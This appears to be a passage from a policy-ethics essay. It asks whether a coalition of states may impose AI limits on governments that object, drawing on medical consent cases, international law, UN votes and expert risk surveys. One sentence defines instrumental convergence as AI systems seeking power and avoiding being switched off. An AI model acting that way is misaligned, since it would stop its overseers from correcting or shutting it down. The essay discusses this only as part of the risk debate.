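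Inspections, licensing and permanent limits on computing power are very unlikely to be urgent in this sense, even if the world needs them soon. They would take months or years to design and set up, and the coalition could use that time to ask. If it imposed them under an emergency rule that it kept renewing, it would be treating a long-term problem as a series of emergencies, each with too little time to ask.

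Governments don't need foreign states' consent for some urgent measures, such as pausing their own companies' most dangerous projects or refusing to sell chips. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is a sensible order if companies and governments start in their own countries. The earlier estimates by Scher and colleagues suggest that this might gain about six months if the United States paused alone, and perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. Two years would be enough for the consultation that Guterres wants, but not for another 13-year negotiation. A coalition in a hurry would do better to propose one specific, temporary limit to the few states with large AI projects than to wait for all 193 members of the United Nations to agree on a framework.

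## What follows when a government or its people have objected?

A government may reject such a proposal. The coalition could then no longer claim that it had no time to ask, but it might claim that the danger is too urgent for the refusal to matter. A Boston hospital made a similar argument in court after one of its doctors forced treatment on a patient who had plainly refused it.

### The case of Catherine Shine

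Catherine Shine, a 29-year-old doctor's daughter, had had asthma for most of her life. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Shine v. Vega* (1999), she was well informed about her illness, and her attacks came and went quickly. On the morning of 18 March 1990, she had a severe attack at her sister Anna's apartment. She agreed to go to Massachusetts General Hospital on condition that the staff give her only oxygen, and a hospital representative assured Anna that they would.

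The staff gave Catherine a mask that delivered medication as well as oxygen. The mask gave her a headache, so she took it off and said she wanted to leave. A blood test showed she was very sick. Jose Vega, the only attending physician in the emergency room, decided to intubate her, that is, to pass a tube through her nose or mouth into her windpipe. She had never needed this before, and she resisted. Vega agreed to try the oxygen mask first. Anna telephoned their father in England, who urged a doctor at the hospital to listen to Catherine and seek her consent. Vega later testified that he made a "conscious decision" not to tell Catherine that her father also opposed the intubation.

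At about 7.40 a.m., after the doctors left the sisters alone, Catherine told Anna to run. A doctor and a security guard caught them at the exit, and the staff strapped Catherine down on Vega's orders. A second blood test, ready at about 8, showed some improvement. Vega had not read it, and said it would not have changed his mind. The intubation began at about 8.25, some 45 minutes after the staff restrained her. Vega never discussed its risks and benefits with Catherine, and nobody asked Anna for consent, although she was still in the hospital.

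Catherine went home the next day. Her family said that she had nightmares, could not work for several months and swore never to go back to hospital. In July 1992 she had another severe attack and did not want to go to a hospital. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, but she died two days later.

Her father sued Vega and the hospital, alleging that the forced treatment led to her death. The trial judge told the jurors that patients may refuse treatment "except in an emergency, life-threatening situation", and they found for the defendants. The state's highest court overturned the verdict. Its judges held that a doctor must have a competent patient's consent even if he is convinced that her life is at risk without treatment. He may presume consent only if she cannot give it and he has no time or opportunity to get it from her family.

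The judges did not find that Vega had broken this rule. He thought Catherine was too confused to understand how ill she was, and defence experts testified that she would probably have died if the hospital had given her only oxygen. The court ordered a new trial, at which the defendants would have to prove that the emergency exception applied. If she was competent, however, showing that intubation had saved her life would not help them.

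The trial judge had also told the jurors that the state's right or duty to preserve its citizens' lives limited Catherine's right to refuse. But the state's highest court had ruled in an earlier case that the interest in preserving life does not override a competent adult's refusal, even when the illness is curable. So a coalition that takes medicine as its model cannot justify overriding a government's refusal by describing how terrible an AI catastrophe would be. It would have to show that the government was not competent to refuse, or rely on a justification other than presumed consent, such as the danger to other countries.

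The court did not rule on whether the intubation led to Catherine's death, but her father's theory is plausible, and it applies to states too. If foreign governments disabled a country's data centre, its leaders might hide their next project and stop reporting accidents. The coalition would need those leaders' help for years to check that the country was keeping to the limit, whereas the hospital needed Catherine's cooperation only that morning.

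### Refusals made in advance

Section 892D's drafters explained that a doctor may not treat an unconscious patient if the doctor has reason to know, from "past refusals or other circumstances", that the patient would not consent.

*Malette v. Shulman*, a 1990 Ontario Court of Appeal decision, shows how far this goes. Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious after a car accident in 1979. A nurse found a card in Malette's purse, written in French, that identified her as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that nobody give her blood under any circumstances. Malette had signed the card, but it was undated and unwitnessed. The doctor, David Shulman, knew about the card but gave her blood because he thought she would otherwise die. He continued even after her daughter arrived and told him to stop.

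Malette recovered and sued for battery. The trial judge awarded her 20,000 Canadian dollars, although he accepted that Shulman had acted professionally and may well have saved her life. On appeal, Shulman argued that he could not tell whether she still held the same belief or would have kept to it if he had explained the danger. The appeal judges answered that he had no reason to doubt the card, and that being unable to advise her did not entitle him to ignore it.

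A president's speech is better evidence of a refusal than an undated card in a purse, but governments change their minds. The United States voted for a United Nations resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in November 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). After the second vote, a coalition could not treat the first as consent. It also shouldn't assume that a future American government will refuse whatever this one refused. Shulman could not ask Malette whether she still meant what the card said, but a coalition can ask a new government as soon as it takes office.

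### Why states get no presumption to begin with

A doctor may presume an unconscious patient's consent until something suggests that she would refuse, but a coalition may not presume a state's consent under article 20 of the International Law Commission's rules. An imposed AI rule that needs this consent is therefore unlawful even if the state has never objected. The coalition would need a different excuse, such as necessity under article 25 or self-defence.

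The International Law Commission also requires a state's consent to be free, and lists error, fraud, corruption and coercion among the things that can invalidate it. One of its examples is Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938, where the Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented and that coercion would have invalidated any consent it gave. A threat to bomb a country's data centres might stop an AI project, but a treaty the government signed because of that threat would not count as consent. Economic pressure is a harder case, because the only coercion of a state that the law of treaties clearly rules out is the unlawful threat or use of force.

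Consent also has limits. If a state lets foreign troops stay for a fixed period, they may not stay longer. A government that lets inspectors look at a data centre has not agreed to let them switch it off.

Under the commission's approach, a state that consents only after the act loses the right to hold the other state responsible, but the act still counts as one it had not agreed to. A coalition might therefore impose a rule and hope that governments approve it later. This is unlikely to work with a government that objected beforehand, since it can preserve its claim by continuing to protest.

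### When refusing help is wrong

Disaster relief is the area of international law that most resembles emergency medicine. In 2016 the commission finished a set of draft articles on protecting people in disasters. They deal with refusals as follows:

- A state has a duty to seek outside help if a disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity to respond.
- Outsiders need that state's consent before they provide aid.
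- The state must not withhold consent arbitrarily.
- It must answer offers of aid in good time whenever possible.

The commission explains that a refusal is not arbitrary if the state can cope alone or has already accepted suitable help from someone else. Even when a refusal is arbitrary, the articles do not authorise anyone to deliver aid by force. This resembles Estlund's view of void refusals, on which someone can be wrong to refuse without giving others permission to act.

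Myanmar's military government severely tested these ideas before the commission had written them down. Cyclone Nargis struck in May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The generals delayed visas for aid workers and kept most of them out of the worst-hit area, while American, British and French warships waited offshore with supplies. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the responsibility to protect and suggested that the Security Council authorise aid without the government's consent. Governments had endorsed that principle in 2005 for genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. China and others opposed him, and the warships never delivered their cargo by force. About three weeks after the storm, the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, persuaded the country's leader to admit foreign aid workers, and the Association of Southeast Asian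 Nations helped to coordinate them.

Kouchner's supporters could fairly call this a failure. People probably died because of the delay, and the government that refused was a dictatorship whose people had little say. The case shows how governments treat refusals in practice, but not that they were right to wait.

The case for overriding a refusal is weaker still for an AI limit. Nobody could doubt that the cyclone had happened, and the survivors were asking for food and shelter. An AI limit takes something away from a country to prevent a harm its government may not expect. That government could also say it can manage the danger with its own laws. Outsiders might find those laws inadequate, but it would be hard to call the government arbitrary for relying on them.

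### What governments have said about AI

The American government has objected more openly than any other large one. On 12 February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the UN General Assembly's scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour and abstentions by Tunisia and Ukraine. The American delegate, who had asked for the recorded vote, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

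In the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she explained that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She said it preferred to work with like-minded nations and wanted to speed up AI innovation.

The vote was not on a safety rule, and Ukraine abstained because it objected to one Russian nominee. So the vote is good evidence that the American government would reject UN control over AI, but weak evidence of how it would respond to another proposed limit.

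Later statements were broader. At a summit in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country totally rejected any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle its growth. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that he also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and to lead "safely and responsibly".

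China's government says it wants international rules. On 15 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He also says in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) that no country or company can find effective solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

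China is much less receptive to American warnings. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo had criticised "fear-mongering" and confrontation the day before his statement. He was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had all called for a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. China would understandably not want an AI limit from people who describe its progress as the threat. Its support for UN governance is also very general, and does not amount to consent to inspections or to any particular limit.

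Other governments have asked for more control. In September, 22 leaders and ministers, including the leaders of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release their models. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities.

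The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised common methods for evaluating advanced AI and faster warnings about serious incidents, and the AI developers among them promised to be able to shut down their own models. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories agreed to no common risk limits, so even they have not consented to the kind of rule a coalition might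 impose.

### What exactly did they refuse?

Catherine Shine accepted oxygen and refused a breathing tube. Her doctor could not treat her acceptance of oxygen as consent to the tube, or her refusal of the tube as a refusal of all care. A government's objection is also to something specific, and there are at least four things it could be objecting to.

| What a state might refuse | Evidence from the debate on AI | What it might still accept |
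|---|---|---|
| The UN's authority | The United States opposed the scientific panel | An agreement among countries of its own choosing |
| A particular rule | At the UN in November 2025, 10 states opposed or abstained on a general resolution about military AI, and 52 on one about AI in nuclear command | A different or narrower rule |
| A particular enforcer | China says no country can solve the problem alone and wants the UN in charge | The same rule under another body |
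| Safety measures as such | Neither the United States nor China has gone this far | Nothing |

A single objection can cover more than one thing. The American delegation explained its vote on the general military resolution as resistance to "centralized control over a critical technology", so it was objecting to an authority as well as to the resolution's text.

The United States and China favour opposite enforcers. The UN would be acting against a known American objection if it imposed a limit, and the United States and its allies would be doing what China has spoken against if they imposed it instead. A coalition therefore could not meet the medical requirement that there be no known objection by choosing a different enforcer, since each obvious choice has drawn an objection from one of the two countries that matter most.

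The two governments may still find something that both accept. They set up a China-US AI Dialogue in September, and Guo says in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) that China is willing to keep talking through it. China is also inviting countries to join the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). The dialogue and the organization both offer a way to seek actual consent.

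If the United States objected only to the UN imposing a limit, a group of democracies still should not presume that it would accept the same limit from them. A patient who turns away one surgeon has not agreed to let another operate. The hospital can use her refusal to decide what to offer next, but it still has to ask her. A government that defends its independence against the UN is also likely to resent an uninvited rule from its friends, because it is protecting its right to the final say.

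Some countries want both safety measures and a share of the decisions. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep advanced AI under human control. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said there that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. In the February debate on the panel, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance. A coalition that cited these countries' support for safety but left them out of the drafting would be ignoring their request for a share of the decisions.

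### When the public disagrees with its government

Americans are more worried about AI than their president's speeches suggest. Polls regularly find that more of them are concerned than excited about it.

If a coalition's rule defies the American government, polls showing that Americans worry about AI are not evidence that the rule respects the American people. Someone can be worried about AI and still be outraged if foreign governments restrict it. Some worried people might be willing to sacrifice very little to reduce the danger. To learn whether Americans would accept an imposed limit, a pollster would have to describe it to them, including who would enforce it and what they would have to give up.

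Even a clear poll result would not let the coalition bypass an elected government, just as a doctor may not take over from a surrogate he distrusts. It could give the coalition a good reason to take its case to Congress and to voters, who can change the government's policy or replace the government.

Elsewhere the public may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who want to limit it. International surveys tend to find more excitement in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. If mostly European governments led the coalition, they might be imposing their own voters' fears on people who are more hopeful about the technology. The evidence is rough, because a person can be both excited and nervous, and online surveys in poorer countries can over-represent urban, educated and affluent people.

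Conversely, a government might sign a strict AI treaty that most of its people dislike. International law would normally count this as the state's consent, so the coalition would not need to presume it, although a later government might try to withdraw from the treaty.

### What silence shows

Of the UN's 193 members, 121 voted or abstained on the scientific panel, and 72 did neither. Some of those 72 delegations may have been absent. Others may have lost their vote, as states do when they fall about two years behind on their contributions to the UN. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. A vote missing because of unpaid contributions should not be counted as a view about AI.

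Missing signatures are hard to interpret for similar reasons. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among the original signatories to the September call for control of AI, but all three had signed the Paris Call by 10 November. Counting them as opponents in September would have been wrong, but their absence was not agreement either. Their November signatures committed them only to the text of the Paris Call.

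For most countries, a coalition could truthfully say that it knew of no objection to a particular AI limit. This would meet only one of the medical conditions, because the coalition can ask a silent government for its answer, just as a doctor can ask a quiet patient who is awake. Most silent countries are also far from building the most dangerous systems. An imposed limit would matter most in the United States and China, whose governments have already said a good deal about whose rules they will not accept.

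## Is denying the danger a refusal or a sign of incapacity?

A coalition could answer the American and Chinese objections as Jose Vega answered Catherine Shine's, by attributing them to confusion. It might argue that a government rejects AI limits only because it doesn't understand the danger, so its refusal doesn't show what it would want if it did. This is the best reply for anyone who wants to keep the medical model after a clear "no". Courts have had to determine many times whether a patient who denies her illness is refusing treatment or is unable to decide.

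### How courts test capacity

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Any one of these failures is enough, but it must be caused by an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain.

The Act presumes that every adult has capacity, and anyone who claims that a person lacks it must prove this on the balance of probabilities. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, such as explaining the choice in simple language. They also may not treat the person as unable to decide "merely because" the decision is unwise.

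American courts use similar tests, but some also ask whether the patient appreciates the information, meaning that she recognises it applies to her. A man who can explain what untreated cancer does but insists that his own tumour is a bruise understands the information without appreciating it. The coalition would have to argue that American or Chinese officials lack appreciation, since nobody doubts that they can understand a report about AI. But a lack of appreciation is the easiest kind of incapacity to confuse with disagreement.

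### Two patients with gangrene

Mary Northern was 72 and lived alone in Nashville. In January 1978 she was in hospital with gangrene in both feet, after frostbite and then burns. The Tennessee Court of Appeals' *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978) gives her chance of survival as 5 to 10 percent without amputation and about 50 percent with it. She refused the operation. The lawyer representing her described her as coherent and intelligent. A psychiatrist also found her generally lucid, but reported that she tended to believe her feet were black from soot or dirt and was certain they would heal.

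Two of the appeal judges visited her in intensive care. She looked at her feet and would not accept that the flesh was dead. When a judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, she answered "possibly". The judges concluded that she wanted both to live and to keep her feet, and could not face having to choose. They held that she was incapable of deciding about the amputation, although she seemed generally of sound mind.

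The judges did not require her to accept the doctors' odds. "Such probabilities are not facts," they wrote. The facts were the condition of her feet and the doctors' belief that she would probably die. Judge Drowota wrote separately that if she had recognised how her feet looked and smelled, and that her doctors were telling her she needed surgery, the court would have respected her decision, however much it conflicted with their advice. Since she did not, he presumed that she would want the better chance of survival, like anyone who had never indicated otherwise.

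Even then, the judges allowed a state official to consent for her only after both of her doctors certified in writing that she needed the amputation immediately to save her life. Complications made surgery more dangerous, and the doctors never operated. She died on 1 May 1978.

The other patient, known as C, was a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital in England. In September 1993 a surgeon found gangrene in his foot and gave him at most a 15 percent chance of survival unless he had his leg amputated below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". But he agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which succeeded. He then asked the High Court to forbid the hospital from ever amputating without his consent.

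*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, describes conflicting evidence about C's capacity. An outside psychiatrist thought C could take in what the doctors told him, even if he did not really believe it. C's own psychiatrist thought him incapable, but the judge discounted her opinion partly because nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. According to The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), the judge asked whether C could comprehend and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to make a choice. He found that C believed it "in his own way" and granted the order.

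C had the more serious psychiatric diagnosis, but he kept his right to refuse and Northern lost hers, because he made a clear choice between his foot and his life, while she would not admit that she had to choose. C also survived an illness that his surgeon had expected to kill him. The surgeon's estimate may still have been right, since it implied that 15 percent of such patients would live, but C's survival illustrates why judges hesitate to make a patient's rights depend on accepting a forecast.

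### Patients who disbelieve and patients who drink

*Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (Practical Ethics, 2024) describes the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare mitochondrial disease who depended on a breathing machine, artificial nutrition and dialysis. Her doctors thought she was dying and proposed palliative care. She did not believe them and wanted experimental treatment in North America, so that she could "die trying to live". She had no psychiatric illness, but in 2023 a judge ruled that she lacked capacity because she could not weigh information she did not believe.

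The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in July 2024, after her death. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity* quotes Lady Justice King's conclusion that a patient's disbelief is relevant to her capacity but does not settle it, even when there is an "objectively verifiable medical consensus" about what will happen without treatment. A patient who rejects that consensus may still be able to understand and weigh it. The hospital lost despite overwhelming medical evidence. A coalition would have much less evidence, because AI researchers have no such consensus about catastrophe.

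Alcohol raises a different doubt about capacity. The Illinois judges contrasted Darlene Allen with Craig Miller, who had the equivalent of 16 drinks in his blood after a car crash in 1987. Doctors wanted to cut into his abdomen to check for internal bleeding, and he told them not to. They strapped him down, anaesthetised him and did it anyway. The trial judge told the jury that being drunk does not make a person of sound mind incapable, and the jury awarded Miller $10,000 in compensation and $100 in punitive damages.

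In *Miller v. Rhode Island Hospital* (1993), the Supreme Court of Rhode Island ordered a new trial. It held that alcohol can remove a patient's capacity but does not always do so. A jury must decide whether the particular patient could reasonably understand his condition, the proposed treatment, and the risks of accepting or refusing it.

The hospital's practice had been to perform this procedure, with or without consent, on accident victims with more than 0.10 percent alcohol in their blood. A coalition might want a similar shortcut, such as treating every government with a large AI industry as too caught up in the race to think clearly. *Miller* suggests that the coalition would have to prove each government's incapacity separately, to someone outside the coalition.

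### What incapacity would mean for a state

A state has no brain to impair, so the coalition would need to show an equivalent impairment. The most plausible is a government whose ruler punishes anyone who brings bad news, so that reports of AI accidents never reach the people who make decisions. A fault in how that government works would keep it from using the relevant information, but a government that has read the same reports and found them unconvincing has no such fault.

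Drowota's distinction between facts and medical opinions is useful for judging a government's view of AI. Public AI models can now complete some tasks that take skilled people a day or more, and many researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe. A government that denied either of these facts would be a little like Northern denying the condition of her feet. If it accepted both and put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, it would only be disagreeing with a forecast. The American government is closer to this second position, since President Trump's promise to watch AI closely would make little sense if he thought it harmless.

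The coalition would also have to help the other government understand the danger before judging it incapable of doing so. It could share its evidence and invite that government's scientists to repeat the tests. If officials refused to look at any evidence, they would begin to resemble Northern, who would not discuss her condition. But they might refuse because they distrust the source, as China's government seems to distrust American executives.

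Proving incapacity would still not justify the rule. Under the Mental Capacity Act, anyone who decides for an incapable person must act in that person's best interests, consider their wishes and values, and involve them as far as possible. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a 73-year-old with a severely infected leg, who would die, perhaps within days, unless doctors amputated his foot. He had schizophrenia and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. Although he lacked capacity, the judge respected his opposition and ruled that forcing the operation would not be in his best interests. A coalition that declared a government incapable would likewise have to take the objections of that government's people seriously.

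### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

A government that dismissed the danger might well seem to be in denial if almost every expert expected a catastrophe, but expert estimates vary widely. The largest body of evidence is the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Some put the risk at zero and others at 100 percent.

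The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives more recent forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by an expert panel of over 300 members. The panel considered a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, later revised) includes estimates from the forecasting website Metaculus, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard.

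| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any time | Median 5 percent; middle 90 percent of answers from 0 to 70 percent |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10 percent of people, by 2100 | Median 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 10 percent if it is rapid |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction from any cause, by 2100 | Mean 5 percent, about 3 points of it from AI |
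| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment, before hearing the speakers | Median between 40 and 60 percent; mean 50.5 percent |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the danger, so its answers are weak evidence of what informed people in general believe. But they show how easily a coalition could find an alarmed group to quote.

The 2026 panel is more useful because it shows one reason for the disagreement. The median expert's risk forecast for 2100 is five times higher if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030 than if it remains only a capable assistant. A government that expects slow progress could therefore agree with the panel on everything else and still put the risk at about 2 percent. The panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth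 of humanity died.

They thought smaller harms were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. A government that said AI could do no serious damage would sharply disagree with this forecast, but one that said AI would probably not kill everyone would agree with most of the researchers surveyed.

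Some of the dissent may still come from ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent of the 111 people surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. The least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. This is the best evidence for the coalition, although the pattern may arise partly because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers.

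If people deny a danger because they don't understand it, explaining it can change their minds, and this can be tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 people sceptical of an AI catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it studied and debated each other's arguments over about two months. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the other group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. The groups were small and chosen because they disagreed, so they might have been unusually hard to persuade. Even so, it would be strange to say the sceptics had not grasped the danger, since they had spent weeks on the subject and nine of the 11 were superforecasters.

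AI models probably can't give a coalition a neutral second opinion. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models and got a median of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But he thinks the models' answers probably reflect published surveys and other training data. Their agreement therefore adds little to the human estimates, and their narrow range understates how widely people disagree.

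On this evidence, a government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has a reasonable disagreement with the coalition. The coalition may still be right about the danger, but that would not entitle it to override the government's refusal. Vega may also have been right that Catherine Shine needed the breathing tube, but he had no right to insert it if she was competent to refuse.

### Does money distort the answer?

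The coalition could reply that a government with a profitable AI industry is not judging the danger honestly. The English doctrine of undue influence might seem to support this reply. *The Right to Choose* also discusses *Re T*, in which T signed a form refusing a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. T may not have known that she might need blood to survive. The Court of Appeal held that her mother's undue influence made the refusal ineffective, even though T had no mental illness.

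If an AI company had bribed the ministers who rejected a limit, the coalition could compare the company to T's mother, since the refusal might not be the government's own. But a government that considers jobs and tax revenue is weighing its country's interests, just as a patient who postpones an operation because she cannot afford to miss work is weighing her own.

Money also affects risk estimates less simply than the reply assumes. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent, well above the median researcher's estimate, while their companies keep building AI. Their interests may have made them more willing to take the risk, but have not obviously made them deny it. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström suspects Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more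 by glory and ambition than by commerce, and adds that high intelligence does not reliably protect against it.

That suspicion is reasonable and justifies checking such people's arguments carefully, but bias doesn't make someone incapable of deciding. A surgeon who earns more by operating may recommend too many operations, yet nobody would take away his right to make decisions about his own body. The coalition's members would have interests too, especially if a limit hurt a rival's companies more than their own. If biased judgement made a government incapable, there might be no capable government left to act as the doctor.

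### Mill's bridge

The bridge in Enoch's example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill says that if a bridge is known to be unsafe, an official may hold back a man trying to cross it without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

Mill then adds the restriction that if there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

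Almost everyone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe describes a danger rather than a certainty, though a few come close to certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, considers it effectively zero. Someone who agreed with Yampolskiy could sincerely compare AI to the unsafe bridge. But Mill's official acts on an established fact about the bridge, and researchers have not established that AI will cause a catastrophe.

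Mill's line may be too strict. If a bridge had a 90 percent chance of collapsing and a man walked onto it believing it was sound, most people would hold him back. They would be justified because he doesn't know the odds. If an engineer has shown him the cracks and he still wants to cross, perhaps because his child is on the other side, the case for holding him is much weaker. The coalition could also show the other government its evidence, but it has no expert whose assessment both sides would accept.

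The coalition might prefer to rely on Mill's exception for people too excited or absorbed to think. Governments racing for superintelligence may indeed be excited. But Mill's examples are conditions in which someone cannot reflect, whereas these governments hold hearings and commission reports over several years. Mill is also considering a man who risks only himself. He accepted force to prevent harm to others, and a government that builds superintelligence takes everybody else onto the bridge with it. (*Does a refusal still count when it endangers others?* takes up that argument.)

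### When is the rule worth accepting?

An example with invented numbers shows how far two sensible governments can differ. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a state 100. An AI rule would halve the risk, but it would cost the state 2 in lost growth and independence. If the state thinks the chance of catastrophe is *p*, it expects to lose 100*p* without the rule and 50*p* + 2 with it. It should accept the rule only if

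50*p* + 2 < 100*p*,

that is, only if *p* is above 4 percent.

| The state's estimate of the risk | Expected loss without the rule | Expected loss with the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 | 2.5 | Refuses |
| 4 percent | 4 | 4 | Indifferent |
| 20 percent | 20 | 12 | Accepts |

The state that puts the risk at 1 percent and the state that puts it at 20 percent care equally about survival, growth and independence, and both calculate correctly. If the worried state says that the sceptical one "would agree if informed", being informed has to include believing that the risk is above 4 percent, which is what they disagree about. The claim is then only that the sceptical state would agree if it shared the worried state's estimate. That is almost certainly true, but it isn't evidence of what the sceptical state wants.

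The coalition could point out that a sceptical government should learn from experts as well as from its own officials. With these numbers, a government that adopted the median researcher's 5 percent would narrowly accept the rule. It would refuse if it used the 2026 panel's 2 percent for slow progress, and accept if it used the panel's 10 percent for rapid progress. Although these estimates are for somewhat different catastrophes, they show that deferring to experts would not settle whether to accept the rule. The government would still have to choose which experts to follow and judge how fast AI would improve.

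The threshold also depends on the other numbers in the example. A state that expected others to cheat might think the rule would remove only a tenth of the risk, and it would then need to put the risk above 20 percent before accepting. If the rule cost 4 instead of 2, the threshold would be 8 percent.

The coalition's strongest answer is that extinction must be far more than 50 times as harmful as a rule. If the harm from the catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.04 percent, and even the state that believed the risk was 1 percent would accept the rule. Many people would find that persuasive. But the rule could also do more harm than assumed, if halting superintelligence meant giving up the medicine it might have made possible.

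### Which is the operation?

The coalition sees dangerous AI as the disease and the rule as the treatment. In Bostrom's heart-patient comparison, superintelligence is the operation, so a rule that halts it would prevent the patient from having surgery.

Each side could therefore accuse the other of denial. The coalition would say that a government pressing ahead refuses to face the risk of extinction. The government would say that the coalition ignores the people who die of age and illness every day, many of whom superintelligence might save. Those deaths can be observed, as the condition of Northern's feet could, but the catastrophe and the claim that superintelligence would prevent those deaths are both forecasts.

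Bostrom's 97 percent limit depends heavily on how much medicine would improve. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years only to 60, instead of 1,400, launching it at once would be worthwhile when

(1 − *x*) × 60 > 40,

so only if the risk *x* was below about 33 percent. Bostrom does not always favour launching at once, either. For many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A government that followed him might reject the coalition's halt today and support a pause later on, which is hardly the behaviour of someone who cannot see the danger.

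Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He expects most people would think it crazy to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. A defender of Bostrom could reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this reply a kind of paternalism, and he would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

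His objection is strong against a government that claims to be giving its people the operation they would want. It is also a problem for the coalition. Some people would hate to gamble with their children's future, but a woman with a fatal illness might accept a large risk for the chance of a cure, and a halt would take that chance from her. Häggström could fairly answer that extinction is permanent while a halt can end, but the woman's loss would also be permanent if she died during the halt.

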